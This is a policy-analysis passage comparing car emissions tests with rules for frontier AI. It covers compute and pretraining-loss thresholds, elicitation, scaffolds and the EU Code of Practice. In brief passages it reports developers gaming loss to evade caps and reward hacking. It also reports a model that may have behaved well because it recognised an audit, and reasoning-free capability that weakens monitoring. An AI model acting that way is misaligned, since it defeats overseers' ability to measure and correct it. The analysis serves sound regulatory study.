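Before the road test, Euro 6 diesels emitted several times as much NOx in realistic driving as on the NEDC. According to DieselNet, the test forced manufacturers to fit more robust NOx controls, greatly increased the number of diesels that comply "under most operating conditions", and led to wider use of particle filters in petrol cars.

Some improvement was inevitable, since a new diesel model that fails the road test can't go on sale. But judging that improvement requires knowing the emissions ceiling. In 2018 a car could emit 160 mg/km, twice the nominal limit, and still pass, so compliance meant much less then than it does under a ceiling of 88 mg/km.

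It is harder to establish how the newer diesels behave on trips that the test would reject. *On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019), a Joint Research Centre report, covers 21 cars driven on the road both inside and outside the permitted ranges. Ten were diesels, but only three of these had approval under the first binding stage of the road test. Three cars can reveal a fault in a particular design, but they are too few to estimate average emissions for all newer diesels.

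### Carbon dioxide stayed in the laboratory

The road test sets no limit for CO2. Official CO2 figures still come from laboratory tests on rollers, though under a better procedure, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The WLTP became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. Its cycle lasts 30 minutes and covers 23 km, about twice the distance of the NEDC, with a higher average speed and a top speed of 131 km/h.

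Regulators can now check the result against actual driving on a large scale. Since 2021, new combustion cars and plug-in hybrids in the EU have had to carry a meter that records the fuel used and distance driven over the car's life. Garages read the meters during repairs and, since 2023, inspectors have read them during periodic inspections, if the owner consents. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses readings from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

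One study found that for cars without a plug, emissions on the road exceeded the official value by 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Users of Spritmonitor, the German fuel-log website, reported a smaller gap of 11–12% over the same years. They had reported a gap of about 37% for 2016 cars under the NEDC, so the new cycle, the WLTP, removed most of the error. An earlier European Commission analysis of 617,000 cars put the gap at 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to InsideEVs' *Europe May Ditch WLTP*.

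The gap is also slowly growing again. Earlier ICCT studies had put it at 8% for 2018 cars. Some of the rise since then may reflect that manufacturers declared inflated WLTP values in the first years. Even so, the gap has a considerable effect on the climate targets. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the official average for new cars fell 28% between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell 15%. Electric cars account for nearly all of the real reduction. Among cars with a combustion engine, the official average fell 16%, while the real average fell just 1%.

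### The plug-in hybrid problem

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery charged from the mains or on an engine. According to Díaz and colleagues, those registered in 2021 emitted about 3.7 times their official CO2 value, and those registered in 2023 about five times. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, found that the ratio had reached six for 2024 cars. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that the group's analysis of 220,000 cars gave an average of 145 g/km on the road, against an official 24 g/km.

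Most of this error comes from an assumption about drivers. The laboratory measures the car once in battery mode and once in engine mode, and then combines the two results:

official CO2 = UF × B + (1 − UF) × G

B is the emissions figure in battery mode, G is the figure in engine mode, and UF is the *utility factor*, the share of distance that the rules assume people drive on electricity. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on the battery and 160 g/km on petrol. Its official value is 40 g/km with a utility factor of 75% and 120 g/km with a utility factor of 25%.

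The assumed electric share has been far too high. Particle.news' *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds* summarises an earlier Transport & Environment analysis of 800,000 cars, which put the assumed share at about 84% and the observed share at about 27%. In LeRaffl's example, these shares give 26 and 117 g/km, a ratio of 4.6. The wrong utility factor could therefore produce most of a fivefold gap even if the laboratory measured both modes perfectly. People charge their cars less often than the rules assume, and the engine sometimes starts during supposedly electric driving.

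The utility factor depends on the car's electric range divided by a reference distance. To lower the assumed share of electric driving, the Commission planned to raise this distance in steps, from 800 km to 2,200 km and then to 4,260 km. At 4,260 km, a car with 80 km of electric range gets the same utility factor as a car with 15 km would have had at 800 km.

The first increase took effect for new models in 2025. The second was due on 29 November 2026, but one day earlier the Commission proposed to delay it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with at least 80 km of electric range. According to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), the Commission argued that the delay would give manufacturers time to invest in better hybrids and encourage longer electric ranges. Germany's carmakers welcomed the proposal, while Transport & Environment had argued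 against cancelling planned updates. The delay would apply retroactively from 29 November. Member states or Parliament can still object, and LeRaffl reports that a committee vote is due on 8 December.

Regulators already have readings from hundreds of thousands of plug-in hybrids, which weakens the case for waiting, and the readings have moved further from the official values each year. The official values also affect how much manufacturers pay, because they owe €95 per new car for every gram per kilometre by which their average exceeds its CO2 target. A hybrid with an official value of 24 g/km lowers that average even if it emits 145 g/km on the road. Measuring real use has exposed the error, but it won't correct the official values unless the law requires regulators to act on the measurements.

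### What Euro 7 changes

Euro 7, the latest EU emissions standard, began to apply to newly approved car and van models on 29 November 2026. It will cover all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027, according to RAC's *Euro 7 emissions standard*. The NOx limit for diesel cars remains 80 mg/km. Euronews' *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes* (2026) says Euro 7 focuses on brakes, tyres and batteries rather than tighter exhaust rules.

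Batteries in electric cars and plug-in hybrids must keep at least 80% of their original capacity after five years or 100,000 km, and 72% after eight years or 160,000 km, according to AusztriaHirek.hu's *Életbe lépnek az Euro 7-es környezetvédelmi szabályok* (2026). New limits cover particles from brakes. Limits on tyre wear will follow, probably from July 2028 for new types of car tyre.

The biggest change for exhaust emissions is in monitoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) requires cars to have an on-board system that uses sensors to track emissions continuously and warns the driver when the emission controls need repair. It also lowers the minimum size of particles covered by the limits from 23 nanometres to 10, and requires cars to comply for longer. Cars will also send their fuel-meter readings to the manufacturer wirelessly, so regulators should get the data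 without waiting for a garage visit.

The preamble to the regulation calls for road tests with "a minimum set of restrictions" that still exclude "biased driving". For the smallest manufacturers, it suggests a laboratory test based on random real-driving cycles, which would keep conditions controlled without giving engineers a known cycle to prepare for.

### What the road test still misses

Short trips are the clearest omission. Exhaust controls work poorly until they are warm, and the original binding rules left out cold starts. Later rules include them, but the urban part of a valid test trip must be longer than 16 km. If a cold start adds 800 mg of NOx, it raises the average by 50 mg/km over 16 km of urban driving, but by 200 mg/km on a 4 km trip, which is more than twice the legal limit.

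The test is also lenient in harsh conditions. A Euro 6e diesel that emits 140 mg/km throughout a trip at −5 °C passes, because the evaluator divides the result by 1.6 and gets 87.5, below the ceiling of 88. Under the Euro 6d rules, a test below −7 °C isn't valid. The cap on climbing excludes many mountain drives, the kind of driving on which the third West Virginia car did worst.

Carbon monoxide is another gap. The Euro 6 rules require testers to measure and record it on the road but set no road limit for it.

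Independent testers can investigate some of these conditions by deliberately testing outside the official limits. Emisia (2017), a Greek emissions consultancy, drove cars on a compliant route and then on a second route with abrupt driving and high altitude, and also ran laboratory tests at temperatures below the regulatory minimum. A regulator could do the same to find out whether a car's emissions rise gradually outside the permitted ranges or jump as soon as it leaves them. A jump would be a reason to inspect the software, because the manufacturer may have designed the emissions controls around the test limits.

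## Whether a rule can avoid elicitation: training compute and pretraining loss

Before deciding how hard testers should try, a drafter should ask whether the rule needs a capability test at all, or could depend instead on how the developer built the model. California, New York and the EU already use training compute this way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

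### Training compute

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU's line of 10²⁵ and under the American one of 10²⁶. The developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the rule will apply. A regulator can check the figure against training logs and the number of chips in use, and no choice of tools or number of attempts will change it.

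However, compute measures what went into a model, and the same amount yields more capability as training methods improve. The early stage of training, *pretraining*, teaches a model to predict text. Developers then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies turned from ever larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on models they already had. This produced OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were much better at reasoning. The shift roughly coincided with faster progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Users can also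 get more out of a finished model by letting it use more tokens, without changing its training compute.

Compute thresholds can miss frontier models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss these models even if it counted every stage of training. Another commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

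Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to 机器之心. That would cover the efficient frontier models, but also many models nowhere near the frontier, a problem the EU already has at 10²⁵.

### What pretraining loss measures

To measure loss, a tester takes some text that the developer kept out of training and splits it into tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss L is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

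L = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(xₙ)]

*Perplexity* is eᴸ, so either number can be calculated from the other. Suppose the text is a line of code with four tokens, and the model assigned the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The logarithms add up to −3.22, so the loss is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.24. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice between 2.24 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. A loss of zero would require the model to assign a probability of 1 to every correct token, which is impossible with real text.

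Pretraining loss appeals to drafters because measuring it only requires running the model on text. The tester doesn't need a scaffold or tools, and doesn't have to decide how many attempts to allow or how to judge an answer.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a system to predict (or equivalently, to compress) a huge amount of data. If surprising new capabilities mainly come from better prediction, a measure of prediction should show when to expect them. 机器之心 lists further reasons to use loss: it sums up broad ability in one number, it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

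Along with the argument, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

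OpenAI may be close to that range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. If the recent rate continued, OpenAI's loss would enter the range within two and a half months and fall below it within four.

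Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These limits would cap development, whereas a capability trigger imposes duties, but a drafter could use the same number for either.

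*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four caveats to the proposal that Pachocki names: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss isn't tied to any evaluation that people can act on, it ignores progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The lack of a link to particular dangers is a serious problem for a capability trigger, because a lawmaker worried about biological weapons needs to know when a model can help make one, and no known value of the loss corresponds to that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

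### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Most importantly, loss stays the same when reinforcement learning makes a model more capable. The table gives Kaplan's examples, as reported by 机器之心 and by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Each company measured loss on its own data, so the losses are comparable only within a company.

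| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. OpenAI's longer record supports this. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite almost three years of progress between them.

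In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. The loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster than before, but their scores on the Epoch index didn't rise correspondingly faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If this is right, part of what a model can do shows only when it can generate more tokens, and no measure of how well it predicts text will capture that part.

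Kaplan's preferred alternative includes an index of capability after all training, so it would still depend on elicitation. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration. The two companies' index scores therefore come from different elicitation conditions, and a law that relied on such an index would have to specify which conditions to use.

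### How a developer could move the number

Loss can also change without affecting what the finished model can do. A developer facing a cap would want its loss to look worse, just as a developer facing a capability trigger may prefer a low test score. 机器之心 gives Kaplan's examples: changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) declines near the end of the run, training partly for a different objective, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Each could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the loss, so a developer can make it worse with almost no harm to its business, whereas lowering the model's general capability also makes its product worse.

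Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones may be hard to tell from ordinary engineering decisions. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and perhaps give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. That extra training is elicitation, so seriously enforcing a loss limit would require some of the work the limit was meant to avoid.

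How much this counts against pretraining loss depends on the alternatives. Davidmanheim (2026) replies to a critic in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but concedes that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

Kaplan also warns that companies could respond to a cap by applying much more reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model. Kaplan considers this more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. In support of this argument, Anthropic published automated audits of four recent models, reported by 机器之心. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the strongest, Fable 5.2.

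The evidence is weak because it covers only four models. Fable 5.2 also showed the most *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell that it is being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. Kaplan acknowledges this, along with OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. It is still unclear which way of building a capable model is riskier. But the incentive Kaplan describes would exist under a trigger as well as a cap. If duties begin below a certain pretraining loss, a developer can avoid them by keeping the model's loss above that level and relying on later training.

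### Each company has its own ruler

Anthropic's published losses range from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026, far below OpenAI's 0.732. The companies measured loss on different private code, and some code is easier to predict, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well. Exhaust measurements would be similarly hard to compare if each carmaker used its own private test cycle.

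Companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. In the four-token example, the negative logarithms added up to 3.22. If another company's software split the same line into six tokens and its model gave the whole line the same probability, the total would still be 3.22, but the loss would be 3.22 / 6 = 0.54 instead of 0.80. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes this difference.

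The problem of private test data can also be fixed, at least technically. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. That party would need access to each model's pretrained version, which companies don't normally sell or publish.

### How fast capability grows at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a loss limit would leave out. *Open-weight* models are ones whose parameters anyone can download, so Ivanov could measure them all on the same text. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted for the differences in tokens, used only text from after the models' training data ended, and fitted the equation

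index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly rise in score among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over the same era, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code. This partly answers the objection that OpenAI's use of code exaggerates its recent progress.

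If the estimate carried over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does. The models in the sample came from developers who were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move the money and staff used for that into later training, and capability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than it did in the sample. Ivanov also left out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it didn't fit on the available machine. Restricting the analysis to a single company could also change the estimate considerably.

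A threshold set at a fixed loss therefore goes out of date. On Ivanov's central estimate, a model just outside the rule will score about seven points higher each year, so the regulator would have to keep raising the loss at which duties begin.

### Using loss and compute to decide whom to test

Some people who accept most of these objections still think loss is the better basis for a rule. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around", as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase. A METR colleague added there that loss is much better than compute alone, because it reflects improvements in how compute is used, which account for a large part of recent progress.

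Larsen and colleagues support even a simple loss cap, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Because the cap doesn't cover later training, they see reason to add other limits, and they expect the parties to amend the standard when someone games it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that capability could then jump if the cap ended or someone stole the methods. A capability trigger poses less of this risk because a developer that accepts the duties can continue past it.

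These are good arguments for using pretraining loss to slow the whole field. They are weaker when a duty depends on whether a particular model can do a specific dangerous thing. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, so a rule based on loss alone would treat them alike.

Both measures work better as a screen for deciding which models to test. A rule could require a capability test for any model that exceeds a compute threshold or falls below a set loss on shared text. It could then set both thresholds cautiously, because a harmless model that crosses one would need a test but wouldn't be subject to the full duties. Since loss gives only a lower bound on capability, a high loss should never exempt a model that exceeds the compute threshold. The rule should also require a new test after substantial further training. Otherwise a developer could test a model like GPT-4o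 once and turn it into something like o1 without testing it again.

With the screen, regulators don't have to test every model. Test results for the models they do test still depend on the elicitation conditions, so the rule has to state those conditions.

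## Choosing whose use the test represents: scaffold, tools and model version

Car emissions tests are a poor guide to whose use an AI test should represent. An emissions test estimates ordinary driving because air quality depends on total emissions from millions of trips. One driver racing up a mountain road hardly changes that total, and the European road test rejects such a trip as too harsh. A danger threshold for AI usually concerns the most that a determined user could get out of a model. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's network, one such user can do the damage even if everyone else uses the model harmlessly.

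Let s(m, c) again be the score of model m under conditions c. For a danger threshold, the quantity that matters is

S(A) = the highest s(m, c) under any conditions c that user A could arrange

A tester can try only some of those conditions, so the best score found is a lower bound on S(A). The not-to-exceed zone for American trucks is a closer precedent than the European test cycles because it also covers every condition within a stated region. Engineers can plot the edges of that zone on a chart, but people can reasonably disagree about what a given user could arrange.

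Cars also change less after sale. Their hardware mostly stays the same, and wear tends to make their emissions worse. A model can become more capable after release without changing itself, because people keep improving the scaffolds (many researchers call them "harnesses"). *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eight coding agents in April and July 2026. The agents had changed so much in one quarter that the researchers had to substantially revise three of their general observations.

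Software can now do some of this improvement automatically. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes a program that proposes changes to a scaffold, tests them and builds on the better ones. With a limit of 15 candidates, it raised a model's average on three benchmarks of programming and tool use from about 55% to 65%. A model that scores just below a threshold at release could therefore exceed it a few months later, so a rule needs to provide for new tests when scaffolds improve.

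### Three users a test can stand for

A test of *ordinary use* copies what most customers do, with the default settings and safety training in place. It suits duties about effects that add up over many users, such as telling customers how reliable a model is or reporting its effects on employment. Its assumptions about users may be wrong, as those in car tests were about how often people charge plug-in hybrids. Developers' usage logs could reveal such an error, as fuel meters did for cars.

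Testing *the developer's own product* means running the model in the software the company sells, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. This suits advertising claims, duties that attach to the product, and rules about harms that could arise inside the company. If a rule concerns AI that can automate AI research, for example, the developer is the relevant user, so the tester should use the company's best internal set-up, which may be better than anything on sale. If the company's engineers routinely get the model to do tasks that it failed in the official test, the test used the wrong set-up.

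The remaining target is a *misuse actor*, the person or group whose harmful use the test should represent. This target suits duties meant to prevent a catastrophe, such as tighter security or holding a model back from release. The rule must specify the actor's skills, staff, money, time and access to the model. "A malicious user" is too vague, because it could mean anyone from a teenager to a state intelligence service.

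A customer who uses a model through the company's servers is subject to its refusals and monitoring, but a thief who has copied the parameters can train the refusals away. Security duties exist because of such thieves, so the test that triggers those duties should assume a thief's access. A test that triggers a duty to have safeguards should likewise measure the model without them. Otherwise a model that refuses every dangerous request would score zero, the duty wouldn't apply, and the developer could then remove the refusals.

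A regulator can check the description of a misuse actor without waiting for an attack. It can recruit people with roughly the stated skills, give them the model and the stated budget in a secure setting, and see whether they get further than the official test did. If they do, the test understated what the model can do. If they fall far short of the official result, the rule may be imposing safeguards against a threat that this actor doesn't pose.

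### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3.2 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting computation, rate limits, scaffolding and tools. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario and "match the expected use context", for instance with equivalent scaffolding or tools.

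The requirement on expected use covers products that the developer plans or is considering. It also covers products that other companies have built on similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use. A company that sells only a chatbot therefore can't ignore the coding agents that others are likely to build on its model.

All these requirements apply at once, so the most demanding one determines how much elicitation effort is needed. Even if the risk scenario involves an amateur and most customers will use a plain chatbot, the tester must match the state of the art, which may be far beyond what either could achieve. On a literal reading, the requirement to match the misuse actor makes a difference only when that actor is better at elicitation than the state of the art, as an intelligence service might be. This approach is cautious, but it doesn't let a signatory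 test at the level of a weak actor even when a weak actor is the real concern.

The appendix also leaves competent testers a lot of freedom. The table gives an invented example in which two of them assess the same model's ability to help someone break into company networks.

| Choice | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse actor | Two amateurs who follow online guides | A criminal gang with professional hackers |
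| Scaffold | A public research scaffold, unchanged | A commercial coding agent, adapted over two weeks |
| Tools | Command line and Python | The same, with network scanners and a searchable copy of the web |
| Model version | Refusals removed | Refusals removed, then fine-tuned on past hacking exercises |

Tester B will probably report a higher score. Tester A can reply that the public scaffold is the one researchers use in published work, and that the appendix mentions fine-tuning only as an example. Signatories write their own risk scenarios, so they also largely choose between amateurs and a gang. A regulator might object that tester A fell short of the state of the art, but the Code doesn't say which scaffold or how much fine-tuning would have been enough.

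Some tests have even looser conditions. During development, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they choose themselves. The Code exempts these evaluations from Appendix 3, even though the results help decide whether a fuller assessment is due.

The choice of scaffold can also distort comparisons between models. Under the Code, a signatory can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks. The Code requires an allowance for measurement error, but it doesn't require both models to run in the same scaffold. A more capable new model could therefore score no higher than the reference because its scaffold was worse. Adding a sentence that requires the same scaffold for both models would fix this.

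### OpenAI's wording and the American cyber tests

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific about the model. Its tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract. Testers therefore use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. They also fine-tune the model if users will be able to do so, for example when OpenAI plans to release the parameters. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds keep improving.

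This wording would rule out some of tester A's choices. It is also clearer than the EU text about why fine-tuning may be necessary, because it ties the decision to the user's access. But OpenAI decides who the adversary is and which scaffold is best, and it can rewrite the framework.

Such wording can also have legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The paper scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Scores were low partly because of discretionary language such as "as appropriate", which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

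The United States government has a capability threshold for hacking, but the test conditions it assumes are not public. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directed agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention scaffolds, tools or effort, and it doesn't identify the attacker whose abilities the benchmark should represent.

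Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The White House still hadn't published the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) notes that the order does not publicly define a covered model.

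There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed offensive tests could show attackers how to evaluate or improve their own systems. That justifies hiding the tasks, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding whether the model had a command line, whether testers switched off its refusals or how skilled an attacker they had in mind. Europe made the mistake of hiding test conditions when it kept the resistance settings for its old car test secret. Five Democratic senators suggested a similar division between tasks and conditions in August, when they asked for an unclassified explanation with a classified annex if necessary.

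### Which scaffold

A rule can name a fixed public scaffold, require the best one available or let developers use their own. This choice can affect scores more than the differences between successive models do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples of this from software-repair benchmarks and contrasts them with the advances of 2 to 4 percentage points that papers often present as meaningful. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

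The most useful controlled evidence comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and working through several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question. The study compared three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting
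- a multi-agent scaffold, in which the model plays three roles: planning, carrying out the steps and checking progress
- a planner-then-executor scaffold, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt

The table shows scores on the harder questions for the strongest model from each company. The ReAct scores for Gemini and both scores for GPT-5.5 follow from the differences Starace reports.

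| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 76% | about 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 69% | 75% |

Opus moves from last with ReAct to first with the multi-agent scaffold. With a threshold of 80%, a rule that specified ReAct would cover none of the three models, while one that specified the multi-agent scaffold would cover only Opus. No single correction factor could convert one set of results into the other, because changing the scaffold adds 28 points for one model and 2 for another.

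The Opus results leave out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mainly affected the multi-agent and planner-then-executor scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap between Opus's two scores shrinks from 28 points to 14 and Opus no longer comes first. ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds, including a full web browser in place of a search tool, so some of the 28-point gap may come from the tools. The multi-agent and planner-then-executor scaffolds shared the same tools but still gave clearly different results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, on the easier questions. So a scaffold's structure can affect results by itself, but the study doesn't show how much of Opus's gain it explains.

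Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's three models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It didn't hold on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. A drafter therefore can't assume that the scaffold will matter less as models improve, especially since dangerous tasks are more likely to resemble the harder questions.

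Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a much larger experiment and found small average effects. He scored 60,112 responses from six models, with and without scaffolds, on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question among several workers and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. The results probably differ from Starace's largely because the benchmark questions need only a single answer, whereas GAIA tasks require the model to find things and act on them.

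The average also hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A rule applies to one model at a time, so an average effect near zero doesn't show that the scaffold has little effect on the model being tested.

Gringras also found a reason for the map-reduce result that the scores alone did not show. When the scaffold split up multiple-choice questions, it usually dropped the answer options, so the workers were answering open-ended questions. Changing only the format of otherwise identical questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. A tester should therefore read what a new scaffold sent to the model before blaming the model for a poor result.

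Studies that remove or change one component at a time give some idea of what a rule needs to specify. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin and colleagues built a system that improves coding scaffolds automatically. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the system started from a scaffold with only a command line and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, another software-repair benchmark. The gains came from tools, long-term memory and "middleware", the code that sits between the model and its tools. Changing the general instructions to the model did not help on its own. A rule that fixes the prompt's wording but leaves tools and memory open would miss most of what affects performance, at least for programming.

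How much a scaffold component helps also depends on the model. *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026) tested scaffolds on NewtonBench, where models run experiments to discover scientific laws. Removing the controller, which manages things like the order of experiments, lowered Gemini 3.6 Flash's score by 13.4 points. Qwen's score fell by 4.8 points and GPT-OSS's by 1.0, but both drops were small enough to be chance.

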